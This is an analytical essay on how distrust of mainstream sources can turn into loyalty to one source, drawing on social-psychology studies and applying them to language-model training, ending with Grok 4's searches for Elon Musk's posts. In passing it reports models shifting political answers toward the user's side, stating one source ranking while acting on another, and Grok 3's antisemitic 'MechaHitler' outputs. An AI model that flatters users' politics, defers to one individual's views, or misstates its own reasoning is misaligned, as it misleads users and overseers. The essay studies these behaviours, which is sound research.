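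According to Nail and colleagues, a label such as "anticonformist" makes sense only in relation to a particular source. A teenager who defies their parents may be conforming to their friends. When a question has more than two possible answers, defying the parents rules out only theirs, and copying the friends determines which of the others the teenager picks.

### Groups that reward and groups that inform

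Sociologists and psychologists use the term "reference group" for the people whose views someone takes as a standard for their own. In 1952 the psychologist Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of such groups. The normative function is to set standards and reward or punish people for meeting or breaking them, and the comparative function is to give people something to measure themselves against.

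One reader of the Vale Letter might praise orrel tea because the other readers mock anyone who doubts it. Another might praise it because so many sensible readers believe in it that doubting it seems unreasonable. The first reader may drop the opinion when nobody is listening, but the second probably won't.

People also use groups as negative standards. Nail and colleagues summarise a theory by Michael Hogg and John Turner that people conform to groups they identify with, stay independent of groups they don't identify with, and anticonform to groups they define themselves against.

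Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont, is the classic study of people changing their reference group. Newcomb surveyed the students' political attitudes from 1935 to 1939. Most came from wealthy, conservative families, while most of their teachers supported President Roosevelt's New Deal. In the 1936 election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate and 9% preferred the Socialist or Communist candidate. Among third- and fourth-year students, the figures were 15% and 30%. Newcomb also followed individual women from year to year and found that they became less conservative.

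According to Hyman (1960), Newcomb explained these changes mainly by the influence of groups, and used personality to explain whether students kept their allegiance to "inherited groups" and, if they didn't, which groups they turned to. The women who gave up their parents' politics still relied on other people. They moved towards views that brought prestige at the college, where students tended to choose liberal classmates to represent them. Some of those who stayed conservative defined themselves against the college but stayed close to their families. In both cases, rejecting one group's politics went with attachment to another group.

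The change lasted. When researchers interviewed many of the same women around 1960, about 60% had preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon. In another follow-up, 73% of participants preferred Walter Mondale in 1984, when he won 41% of the national vote. Women with liberal husbands and friends were more likely to have stayed liberal, so the people they chose to be around after college may partly explain why they did.

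The Bennington study is limited because students were not randomly assigned to the college. Families who chose an experimental college might have had daughters who were more open to change, and the Depression was shifting political opinion everywhere.

### A lottery for housing

Alberta and Sidney Siegel found a way around part of this problem in a study published in 1957. At a large private university, many first-year women wanted to move into the prestigious Row houses, former sororities whose residents tended to hold more authoritarian attitudes than other students. A lottery determined who got in. The Siegels gave 28 women who had all wanted to live there a questionnaire on authoritarianism and ethnocentrism before and after the following year.

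The women who had moved into Row houses changed least. Those who lost the lottery but still wanted to move in became less authoritarian, and those who lost and no longer wanted to move in changed most. Both the group a woman lived with and the group she hoped to join seemed to affect how much she changed.

The lottery supports only the first of these conclusions, because it determined where the women lived but not which of the losers would stop wanting a Row house. A woman might have become less authoritarian because she had stopped admiring the Row houses, or the change in her attitudes might have come first. With only 28 women, the differences are also uncertain.

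### The same policy from the other party

Experiments on political parties separate the effect of a source from that of its message more cleanly, because researchers can attach either party's name to the same policy. In the first of four studies in *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare programme. One version of the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with medical insurance, food stamps, housing subsidies and job training. The other paid $250 a month, with partial insurance, and stopped after 18 months. The report said that 95% of House Democrats and only 10% of House Republicans supported the programme, or the reverse.

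These are the average ratings from 72 students, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

| Programme | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh programme that Democrats supported to a generous one that Republicans supported, and conservatives had the reverse preference. Cohen concludes that the party's position eliminated the influence of the policy's content. The table doesn't seem to fully support this, because both groups gave higher ratings when a party backed the programme it would normally oppose. Perhaps the students found a party more convincing when it argued against its usual beliefs.

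Unlike the first study, the later ones included a group that read about the programme without the parties' positions. In the second study, liberal students who heard nothing about the parties rated the generous programme 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. The generous programme's rating fell to 3.20 among students told that Republicans backed it, and the harsh one's rose to 5.00 among those told that Democrats backed it. Students who said they knew more about welfare were no less affected.

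Across the later studies, information about the parties shifted the average rating of a policy by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Switching from the generous to the harsh programme shifted it by 1.4 to 1.7 points among students who didn't know the parties' positions. The source and the content therefore had about the same size of effect in these experiments when each could act alone.

Some of the reports also quoted politicians, so students might have been responding to an argument in the quotations. Cohen checked this with 29 liberals, using reports without the quotations. Those who learned that Democrats opposed the generous programme rated it 4.07, compared with 5.20 for those who learned nothing about the parties. The party's opposition still lowered ratings, but only to near neutral.

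In the third study, students who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details. The fourth study suggests that the party's position changed how students understood the policy. After reading that Democrats opposed a job training programme, liberals were more likely to describe it as offering menial work or low pay. These liberals also had to write an editorial that they thought policymakers would use, and 71% wrote against the programme, while 76% of liberals who hadn't heard the Democrats' position wrote in favour.

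Students in the first study rated their party's influence on their own opinions at 3.25 out of 7 and the influence of the policy's details at 5.71. Asking people whether they follow a source is evidently a poor way to find out. The same was true of language models that stated one ranking of sources and acted on another.

Cohen recruited small groups of committed partisans at a university, which probably made the effect larger than it would be among ordinary voters. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, surveyed a wider group. Donald Trump had made statements on both the liberal and conservative sides of policy debates, so the researchers could truthfully present him as supporting either. If Republicans cared most about conservative principles, they should have followed Trump only towards conservative positions.

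Many followed Trump whether he took the liberal or the conservative position. Strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so. The last group is the most surprising, since someone with firm conservative principles has a good reason to reject a liberal policy whoever supports it. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideology does. A later study with a similar design, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, again found that people followed Trump, but less on issues that mattered more to them.

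This comes close to source loyalty, but it doesn't show that rejecting the mainstream led anyone to Trump, because most of the people who followed him already supported him.

### Is it loyalty?

A voter who changes position after learning where a party stands may be making an inference. Someone who learns that Republicans support a welfare bill might reasonably guess that it is cheaper than it sounds. Coppock (2025) reviewed a book that attributes such changes to partisan motivated reasoning, a tendency to reach whatever conclusion suits one's own party. His reanalysis of the book's experiments confirms that a party's support for a policy makes its own voters like the policy more and the other party's voters like it less. But he argues that inference and motivated reasoning predict the same differences between groups of voters, so we can't tell from those differences which explanation is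 right.

Inference explains Cohen's early studies less convincingly, because the reports gave the students the monthly payments and time limits. The students could still have suspected a flaw that the reports left out. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to rule out such hidden information or measure what people infer from the party's support.

If people use parties as shortcuts, giving them more information about a policy should make them rely less on their party's position. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested this in two large experiments with American adults. Policy information did reduce that reliance, but making people think harder without giving them more information did not. According to *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, earlier work by John Bullock similarly found that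 policy information matters more than the party when people read an extensive description of an issue.

But knowing more about a policy doesn't always make people more independent. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of Tappin and Mckay's study, notes that some people may search the details for clues about which position suits their social group. A conservative who learns that a programme expands food stamps might oppose it because conservatives usually oppose food stamps, even without hearing the party's position. That person would appear to be judging the policy on its merits.

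People can also follow a leader and respond to evidence at the same time. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They gave American partisans 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. This did not reduce the messages' effect, as it should have if loyalty made people ignore arguments.

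The arguments had about the same effect whether or not people were told that their leader opposed the policy. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that partisans seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. To take invented figures, if an argument moved people 5 points towards a policy and their leader's opposition moved them 8 points away, both together would move them about 3 points away. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under several further checks.

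A judgement influenced by both arguments and a leader's position isn't necessarily sound. Someone who gives the leader far too much weight can still respond normally to arguments and side with the leader most of the time. A researcher who tested only whether people respond to evidence would miss their dependence on the leader, while testing only the leader's influence might lead to the wrong conclusion that evidence has no effect.

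Party influence is also weaker when people suspect the party's motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which some partisans were told that their party had adopted a position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. They followed the party much less than partisans who learned only its position. A loyal follower of the Vale Letter, by contrast, would follow it just as closely after its publisher started selling tea.

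Outside experiments, the effect of hearing a party's position may be small. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, reports that party positions in real news stories barely changed most people's views on policy. Real stories contain more information than the short texts in many experiments, and readers may already know where the parties stand. Years of hearing the same party's positions could still have a large effect, even if one more news story has little.

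### The appeal of an unpopular belief

Party supporters follow a large group, but some people are drawn to a belief because few others hold it. Contrarian training rewards something closer to this second tendency.

In *Too Special to Be Duped* (2017), Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty used questionnaires to measure people's need to feel unique and their conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that powerful groups are plotting in secret. In three studies, people with a greater need to feel unique tended to score higher on conspiracy mentality, though the association was modest.

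In the third study, the researchers invented a conspiracy theory about smoke detectors. They told some participants that most survey respondents believed it and told others that only a minority did. Participants with a strong conspiracy mentality found the theory more convincing when it was supposedly a minority belief. Since the researchers had made up the theory, the participants couldn't have heard it before or had friends who believed it.

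An attraction to unpopular beliefs wouldn't necessarily make someone loyal to one source. Suppose a man reads the Vale Letter because none of his colleagues has heard of it. If the newsletter becomes popular and the whole office starts drinking orrel tea, he has a reason to find another. A desire to belong, by contrast, would make the newsletter more attractive to him as he made friends among its readers.

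People who all want to be different can end up alike. Smaldino and Epstein (2015), in *Social conformity despite individual preferences for distinctiveness*, proved this for simulated people who keep adjusting their positions to stand out. Suppose half of a population wants to be half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the opinions are) above the average opinion, and the other half wants to be half a standard deviation below it. Once everyone has moved to their preferred place, the spread is half what it was. Everyone is now a full standard deviation from the average, which is farther than they wanted, so they move inwards and the spread halves again. After ten rounds, it is less than a thousandth of the original.

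This convergence depends on people wanting only a modest distance from the average. If they all wanted to be two standard deviations away, the spread would double each time they adjusted. Smaldino and Epstein's model shows that contrarians can converge despite wanting to be different, but not that they usually do, because it can also produce lasting differences.

### One new authority, or flatter trust?

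People who distrust official sources might transfer their trust to one alternative, or they might come to see all sources as about equally credible. The best evidence comes from *Using Power as a Negative Cue* (Imhoff, Lamberty and Olivier Klein, 2018), which examined trust in sources of historical knowledge through a survey of 275 people and three experiments with 884 more. The higher people scored on conspiracy mentality, the less credible they found powerful sources and the more credible they found powerless ones.

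The headline of PsyPost's *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias* (2018) describes a weaker preference for historical experts, not a preference for amateurs over experts. People with this mentality seem to trust a professor and an amateur more equally.

Equal trust may sound fair, but it can waste information. Suppose experts are right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and amateurs about 60%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that both answers start out equally likely. When an expert answers yes and an amateur answers no, the odds that the answer is yes are

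(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 8/3,

or about 73%. Someone who trusts both equally would put it at 50%. Imhoff makes a similar point in the interview with PsyPost. Nobody can check everything personally, so people need some bias towards particular sources, and a university affiliation or a reputable outlet can be a valid clue.

These experiments support the idea that people who reject the majority view trust sources more equally, rather than adopting a single new authority. But the experiments compared types of source, so they couldn't have detected devotion to one particular writer. They also measured how credible people found a source at only one moment. Someone who trusts fifty sources equally may still hear from only one of them every morning, and come to share its opinions through repetition. Following the same people for several years and recording what they read would show whether they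 continue to trust sources equally.

Researchers also can't randomly assign people to distrust authority. Conspiracy mentality is correlated with many other differences between people, including bad experiences with institutions, and any of these could affect whom they trust. Training two copies of a model, only one of them on contrarian answers, would avoid this problem.

### What a model has no reason to want

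At Bennington, agreeing with the college brought students friends and standing. Kelley's normative function applies only loosely to a language model, which has no friendships at stake. Graders reward and penalise its answers, but only during training. For decades after college, the Bennington women went on choosing husbands and friends who supported their opinions. A model with fixed weights keeps behaving as it was trained to without such support.

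The desire to be unique doesn't carry over well from people to models either. A reward for departing from expert opinion depends on what the experts say, not on how many people read the Vale Letter. The reward would therefore not push the model away once the newsletter became popular, unless the experts also came to agree with it. In this respect, a model could be more loyal to a source than a human contrarian.

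Language models can still adopt a group's positions without wanting to belong to it, because they learn from text by people who do. Several models shifted their political answers towards the user's side when the conversation revealed which side that was. A model playing a devoted Republican might, like Cohen's students, support a welfare programme because Republicans back it, since such a person would probably write that way.

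The experiments on partisans are most useful as designs for testing language models. Adding policy details made people rely less on their party, so an experimenter could add evidence about orrel tea to the prompt and check whether the Vale Letter's opinion then has less effect on the model's answer. The experimenter could also measure how much the same evidence changes the model's answer when the Vale Letter disagrees with that evidence. Partisans responded to evidence even when their leaders disagreed with it, but they still followed their leaders, and a model might do the same.

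## How can distrust of the mainstream end in trust of one source?

In the experiments on historical sources, people who distrusted powerful institutions rated experts and amateurs more equally. This is very different from devotion to one newsletter, but their trust could still narrow over time. People often judge a source by whether it agrees with them, then judge new claims by their source. Someone who starts with a mistaken belief will give more credit to sources that agree with it, and those sources can then change their beliefs about other subjects.

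### From tea to banks in two updates

Suppose that orrel tea does nothing for colds, but a reader is 90% sure that it shortens them. The reader comes across a newsletter, the Vale Letter, and thinks it equally likely to be careful, meaning right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, or careless, meaning right about 50%. The newsletter then claims that the tea shortens colds.

A careful newsletter would make this claim if the tea works and the newsletter is right, or if the tea doesn't work and the newsletter is wrong. Given what the reader believes, the probability that a careful newsletter would make the claim is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a careless newsletter, it is 0.5. The odds that the newsletter is careful rise from 1 to 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, so the probability rises from 50% to 62%.

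The next issue claims that a local bank is about to fail, which the reader had thought 20% likely. The reader now expects the newsletter to be right about 75% of the time (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.5), so the odds that the bank will fail become

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 0.75,

or 43%. A reader who knew that the tea did nothing would have counted the first claim as a mistake. That reader would think the newsletter only 17% likely to be careful and put the bank's failure at 25%.

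If the Vale Letter confirms four more of the first reader's mistaken beliefs, each held with 90% confidence, the reader will think the claim about the bank is 62% likely instead of 43%. Official sources lose credibility in the same way. If the reader starts out 80% sure that a medical body is careful, one denial that the tea works lowers this to 59%, and disagreement on all five subjects lowers it to 2%.

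The reader applies Bayes' rule correctly and errs only in the starting beliefs. But the reader also assumes that a source is equally reliable on every subject. Someone who thought the newsletter's record on tea revealed nothing about its reliability on banks would still consider it equally likely to be careful or careless about them, and would put the probability of the bank's failure at 37%.

Experiments on news readers support the idea that people judge claims by their source. News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) describes a Knight Foundation study in which people saw articles from outlets such as the Associated Press and Breitbart, with or without the outlet's name. On the whole, people trusted the articles less when they saw the name. According to the Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?*, the people who most distrusted the news media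 also tended to be the most biased when they rated articles. This correlation doesn't show whether distrust made them biased.

### A small bias and a large gap in trust

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, built a mathematical model of this loop. In each period a new question comes up, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. People hear a source's report, s, and also reach a conclusion of their own, x, by reasoning or from experience. With everything scaled to have a variance of 1,

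s = αω + βr + noise,

x = aω + br + noise.

Here ω is the truth, r is the conservative position on the question, and −r is the liberal position. Neither position is related to the truth. The source has accuracy α and bias β, and the person's own reasoning has accuracy a and bias b.

People never find out the truth, so they check sources against their own conclusions. They also take their own reasoning to be unbiased, although it may not be. Over many questions they learn how strongly a source's reports correlate with their conclusions, and this correlation equals aα + bβ. Since they believe that b is zero, they attribute all of it to the source's accuracy and divide by a:

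trust = α + bβ/a.

The last term can be large even when b is small, because a is also small for anyone who can't work out much about masks or elections on their own. For example, someone might have an accuracy of 0.1 and a conservative bias of 0.08. The sources in this table are invented.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias | This person's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
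| Liberal | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.26 |

The person trusts the conservative source most, though it is less than half as accurate as the neutral one. The negative figure means they expect the liberal source to be wrong more often than right.

In the main version of the model, people can consult only one source at a time. They try all the sources for a while and then settle permanently on the one they trust most. Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to producing loyalty to one source, but much of that loyalty results from limiting people to one source at a time. People with different biases also end up with different favourites.

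Gentzkow and colleagues also let people see every source in every period, which doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. Suppose there are three sources, one neutral and two partisan. Slightly biased people who could choose only one would choose the neutral source, but when they see all three, they also give some weight to the partisan source on their side, so disagreement grows. More strongly biased people who could choose only one would choose a partisan source more extreme than they wanted, and for them seeing all three reduces disagreement.

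People's reading habits are fairly mixed. In an experiment by Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021), partisans could see where articles came from, and 36% of those they opened were from sympathetic sources, 33% from neutral ones and 31% from hostile ones. This is evidence against the idea that people come to read only one source, but weaker evidence against the idea that they come to trust only one, because they can read an article without believing it.

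In this model, a monopoly outlet whose audience is evenly split between the two sides earns most by being accurate and neutral, and partisan outlets appear only when competitors enter. By the same reasoning, an outlet whose whole audience leaned one way would do best to lean with it. Having only one source is therefore less of a problem in this model than having an audience with a shared bias.

The yardstick can be something other than a person's own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues mention the Bible, a parent, or a news source in which someone has extraordinary faith from the beginning. They also show that a person with no yardstick could never learn which sources are accurate, so someone who rejects every established authority still needs something to check other sources against. If the Vale Letter fills that role, its errors will never count against it, and other sources will gain or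 lose trust depending on whether they agree with it.

### Why unrelated beliefs go together

The reader acquired two unrelated beliefs, one about tea and one about banks, from the same newsletter. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) shows that groups can come to share such sets of beliefs without a newsletter, even when everyone honestly tests their beliefs and shares what they find.

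Each simulated person faces two unrelated problems. In each, they choose between an action that works half the time and a newer one that, as far as they know, could be better or worse. The newer one is in fact better. People start with random beliefs, and in every round those who think a newer action is better try it several times and report the results to everyone.

They believe a report less if it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from theirs. Let P(E) be the probability that a listener gave to a result before hearing of it. Afterwards the listener's confidence that it really happened is

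P′(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E)),

or zero if that is negative. Here d is the distance between the two people's beliefs and m is the general level of mistrust. The listener then updates a hypothesis H by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

P′(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not E) × (1 − P′(E)).

When d equals 1/m, P′(E) is the same as P(E), so the report has no effect. Beyond that distance, listeners come to think the result less likely because that person reported it, and their belief moves the wrong way. (In a second version of the model they simply ignore such reports.)

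The distance d combines both subjects, so if two people differ by d₁ on the first and d₂ on the second, then d = √(d₁² + d₂²). Suppose m is 1. Two people who are 0.8 apart about tea but agree about banks can still learn from each other. If they are 0.8 apart on both, the distance is 1.13, and they stop learning from each other about either subject.

Without mistrust, everyone ends up agreeing, though occasionally on the wrong answer. As mistrust grows, the group increasingly splits, and people who agree on one problem tend to agree on the other. If the group is divided on the first problem, opinion on the second often splits along the same line, but which side holds which belief is a matter of chance. High mistrust can produce four camps, one for each combination of beliefs.

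Mistrust also makes the group less accurate. People who wrongly think a newer action is worse never try it, so they depend on reports from those who do to correct the mistake, but they have stopped believing those people.

Weatherall and O'Connor claim only that factions could form this way, not that real ones do. If people instead trusted anyone who agreed with them on at least one subject, that could bring them together. The assumption that agreement on one subject affects trust on another has some experimental support. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a study in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person had different politics.

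None of the camps has a leader, because everyone reports to everyone and has the same standing. But bundles of beliefs like these would still show up in what people write. A language model could learn that doubts about medical advice go with doubts about banks, without learning to trust anybody. This might partly explain why training a model on musical taste also changed its politics.

### Contrarians who move together

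Touboul (2014), in *The Hipster Effect*, shows that people who all try to oppose the majority can end up making the same choice. Each person in the model has one of two styles, such as having a beard or being clean-shaven. Mainstream people tend to switch towards the more common style and hipsters away from it, but both find out which is more common only after a delay, τ. In a very large population, the average style z changes at the rate

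dz/dt = −2 [z(t) + (2q − 1) tanh(g z(t − τ))],

where z is 1 if everyone has a beard and −1 if nobody does, q is the share of hipsters, and g is how strongly people react to a trend. The function tanh keeps the reaction within limits.

If most people are hipsters and there is no delay, they cancel out every trend as it starts, so the styles stay evenly mixed. With a long enough delay, they overshoot. They notice that beards have become common and start shaving, without seeing that the others are shaving too. By the time they find out, nearly all of them are clean-shaven, so they all grow beards again.

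This happens if λ = (2q − 1)g is greater than 1 and the delay is longer than

(π − arctan √(λ² − 1)) / (2√(λ² − 1)).

For λ = 2 this is about 0.6, where 1 is the average time that people keep a style when there is no trend.

The hipsters synchronise without a leader, because they all react to the same outdated information and nobody has more influence than anyone else. The delay has this effect only when hipsters are the majority. Touboul found that a hipster minority can also synchronise without delay, but only if influence is unequal, with mainstream people strongly following the hipsters and the hipsters strongly opposing the mainstream. The model also has only two styles, so everyone who rejects one must choose the other.

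Contrarian training could have a similar result. If several developers trained models to reject the same year-old record of expert opinion, the models might agree on many yes-or-no questions. An observer might suspect that the models had all learned from the same newsletter, when they had only been trained to reject the same answers.

### Discrediting rivals in advance

The models so far start with people willing to hear everyone. A source can also give its audience reasons to dismiss other sources before hearing them. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses this to distinguish two kinds of group. In an epistemic bubble, people don't encounter outside views, perhaps because all their friends read the same things. In an echo chamber, they may encounter plenty of outside views, but they have learned to regard the people who hold them as dishonest or unreliable.

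Seeing the information they have been missing can be enough to free people from a bubble, but it may make things worse in an echo chamber. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that orrel tea works and hears a medical body deny it. If the reader thinks the medical body is right 90% of the time, the denial lowers the odds that the tea works from 4 to 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, a probability of 31%. Now suppose the Vale Letter has already convinced the reader that drug companies pay the medical body to deny that the tea works, whether or not it does. The denial is then no evidence, and the reader stays at 80%. The newsletter also correctly predicted the denial, which may raise the reader's trust in it.

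Nguyen's main example is the American conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, as analyzed by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. In their analysis, Limbaugh consistently attacked the mainstream media, gave listeners a private vocabulary, and explained opposing views in ways that also cast doubt on the integrity of the people who held them. They suggest that this made followers dependent on "a single source or group of sources". This wording leaves open whether followers relied on one authority or several, since Limbaugh also had a small circle of approved allies.

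Sources that seem separate can all be repeating one source. Nguyen imagines the followers of Guru Jane, who repeat whatever she says without thinking. Hearing a claim from ten of them should count for no more than hearing it from her. A person who forgets this might feel well informed while relying entirely on Jane. Language models are prone to a similar mistake and have given extra weight to a claim just because it appeared twice.

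Distrust of outsiders can be justified. A medical school that teaches its students to disregard quacks also creates a large gap in trust between insiders and outsiders. The students are better off than Limbaugh's listeners only if the school has good reasons for its distrust, and Nguyen thinks this is very hard to judge from inside.

### When a lie seems authentic

The sources described so far gained trust by seeming accurate, but Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) found in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* that supporters can see a candidate as more authentic because of an obvious lie.

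Participants in two online experiments read about a college election whose main issue was a ban on alcohol. The researchers gave them a sham personality test and told them, at random, that they had the same personality type as one of the two candidates. In one version, the candidate who opposed the ban correctly said that a study supporting it hadn't been peer-reviewed. In the other, the study had been peer-reviewed, so the same statement was a lie that anyone could check, and the candidate added a misogynistic remark about the study's authors.

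The researchers also varied whether the system seemed fair to the candidate's group. In the first experiment's unfair version, the rival candidate used student government for personal advantage and ignored a student who needed help. In the second's, the college authorities favoured newcomers over the candidate's group. These are the average ratings of the candidate's authenticity, from 1 to 7, by participants of the same type:

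| Experiment | System | Honest candidate | Lying candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Seems unfair | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| First | Seems fair | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Second | Seems unfair | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Second | Seems fair | 4.72 | 3.68 |

The lie made the candidate seem more authentic to the candidate's own group only when that group had a grievance. When the system seemed fair, the lie made the candidate seem less authentic. Participants in the other group never rated the liar as more authentic than the honest candidate. The pattern was similar among Donald Trump voters and Hillary Clinton voters.

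Hahl and colleagues explain this as a form of protest. By breaking rules the establishment cares about, the candidate gives up any chance of its approval, which makes the promise to fight for the aggrieved group more credible. In the first experiment, when the system seemed unfair, either the lie or the offensive remark alone also made the candidate seem more authentic, but less so than the two together.

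People can find a liar authentic without believing the lie. Shortly after the 2016 election, the researchers surveyed 402 people about Trump's claim that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming. Among Trump's voters, 61.8% rated him as highly authentic, but 68.8% rated the claim as highly false. The 68.8% is probably too high, because the survey had just told them the claim was untrue. Even so, supporters can evidently stay attached to someone without accepting everything that person says.

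The reversal test from earlier would miss this kind of attachment, because it measures whether agreement changes when the source changes position. The attachment could still affect contrarian training. Graders with a grievance might reward an answer for its defiance while knowing it is false, and the score wouldn't show that they hadn't believed it.

### From a faction to one authority

Agreement among sources rarely leads a reader to trust one above the rest. If five equally trusted newsletters all say that orrel tea shortens colds, the reader's trust in each rises by the same amount, so something else has to set the Vale Letter apart from the other four. The assumptions of these models suggest three conditions that could do this, though none of the models tests them together.

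To become the only source a reader trusts, a source has to cover nearly every subject. Someone who trusts a newsletter that covers only tea still needs another source on banks. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, every source reports on every question. Broad coverage gives a source more chances to disagree with its readers, but claims on subjects where readers have no opinion don't reduce their trust. A reader who thinks a claim is 50% likely expects careful and careless newsletters to make it equally often, so hearing it tells them nothing about which kind they are reading.

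The source also has to discredit its rivals, including other dissenters. If the Vale Letter attacks only the medical bodies, all five newsletters benefit. To become the sole authority, it would have to persuade readers that the other four are frauds or secretly work for the drug companies.

Finally, the source has to be easy to consult. A reader who trusts two newsletters almost equally but has time for only one might choose the one that arrives by email every morning. After a year, the reader would know that newsletter's views on dozens of subjects and the other's on hardly any.

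### Which conditions exist in training?

None of these studies involved language models, so any parallels with training are inferences. The closest parallel is that people in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues judge sources by their own reasoning, which they assume is unbiased, much as reinforcement learning treats the grader's reward as correct. If the graders share some of the Vale Letter's mistakes, answers that follow it will receive higher rewards than its accuracy justifies. The experiment with random tags showed that language models can also learn from a source's record, so a model might absorb the newsletter's claims about subjects the graders never marked.

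Broad coverage has a clear counterpart too, since following a source can earn reward only on questions that it has discussed.

Contrarian training discredits only some of the Vale Letter's rivals, because it penalises the answers of official bodies but not those of other dissenters. It would discredit those dissenters too only if the graders marked down the other newsletters' opinions or the training answers repeated the Vale Letter's attacks on them.

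The loops between people have no obvious counterpart in the training of a single model. The model doesn't exchange evidence with others whom it might stop believing, it has no grievance of its own, and it doesn't usually select its training data.

That last difference disappears when a model has a search tool. Experts' views on a subject may be scattered over hundreds of long papers, while a person who posts short, definite opinions in one public place is easy to look up. If answers based on those posts earn good scores, reinforcement learning will make the model search for them more often. The model can then follow that person's opinions on subjects that arose after it was trained.

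## Why did Grok look up Elon Musk's opinions?

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts on the social network X before answering a political question. The records show that Grok did consult Musk's opinions at least some of the time. They don't show that it did so because it had learned to distrust mainstream sources, although xAI had instructed it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

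### The same question, different searches

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and told it to answer in one word. Grok displays a running summary of its reasoning, called a trace, so Willison could see each search. According to the trace, Grok had no personal opinions, but the topic was controversial and a search might help. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its stated reason was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

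Willison got this result on his first attempt, which makes it better evidence than most of the screenshots in circulation, because people tend to share only strange results. If Grok had searched for Musk's views just 5% of the time, a single attempt would probably not have shown it. Willison had heard about the searches from Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist who had posted a recording of a similar run. By Howard's count, 54 of its 64 citations were about Musk, though some may have been news articles about Musk's views rather than Musk's own posts.

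Another user asked the same question and got the opposite answer. In that run, Grok searched X for posts from its own account, found no recent ones on the subject, and then searched the web for reports of its own stance before answering "Palestine".

Willison also changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". This time Grok did not follow the instruction to answer in one word. It ran three web searches and two searches on X, then wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side.

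| Question | What Grok searched for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who do you support? (Willison) | Musk's stance and Musk's posts | Israel |
| Who do you support? (another user) | Grok's own past statements | Palestine |
| Who should one support? (Willison) | Five searches of the web and X | A long comparison |

Grok also searched for Musk's views on topics other than the Middle East. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration to the United States. Grok didn't look up Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

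A handful of runs can't show how often this happened or how much the wording mattered, because the same prompt can produce different searches from run to run. Twenty runs of each wording would have helped a lot. If Grok had searched for Musk in 15 of the 20 runs with "who do you" and 5 of the 20 with "who should one", the gap would have been more than three times its standard error.

Even a perfect count would measure only how often Grok consulted Musk's posts, and Grok might have answered "Israel" without reading any of them. To find out whether Grok followed his opinions, someone would need to run the reversal test, giving it search results in which Musk took the other side while the evidence stayed the same.

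### What was in the prompt

Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that xAI had told Grok to look up Musk's opinions, partly because Grok would readily repeat its system prompt when asked. The prompt didn't mention Musk, and neither did the instructions for the search tool, which Willison also got Grok to print.

Two lines did apply to political questions. In the first, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial query needed a search, and added, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." In the second, xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Willison was surprised to find the second. xAI had recently removed similar wording from Grok 3's prompt, apparently because that version had made antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

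Neither line amounts to contrarian training. Both are only prompt instructions, and neither requires dissent as such. A politically incorrect claim still needs support, and a search that represents all parties would include the mainstream ones.

### How xAI explained it

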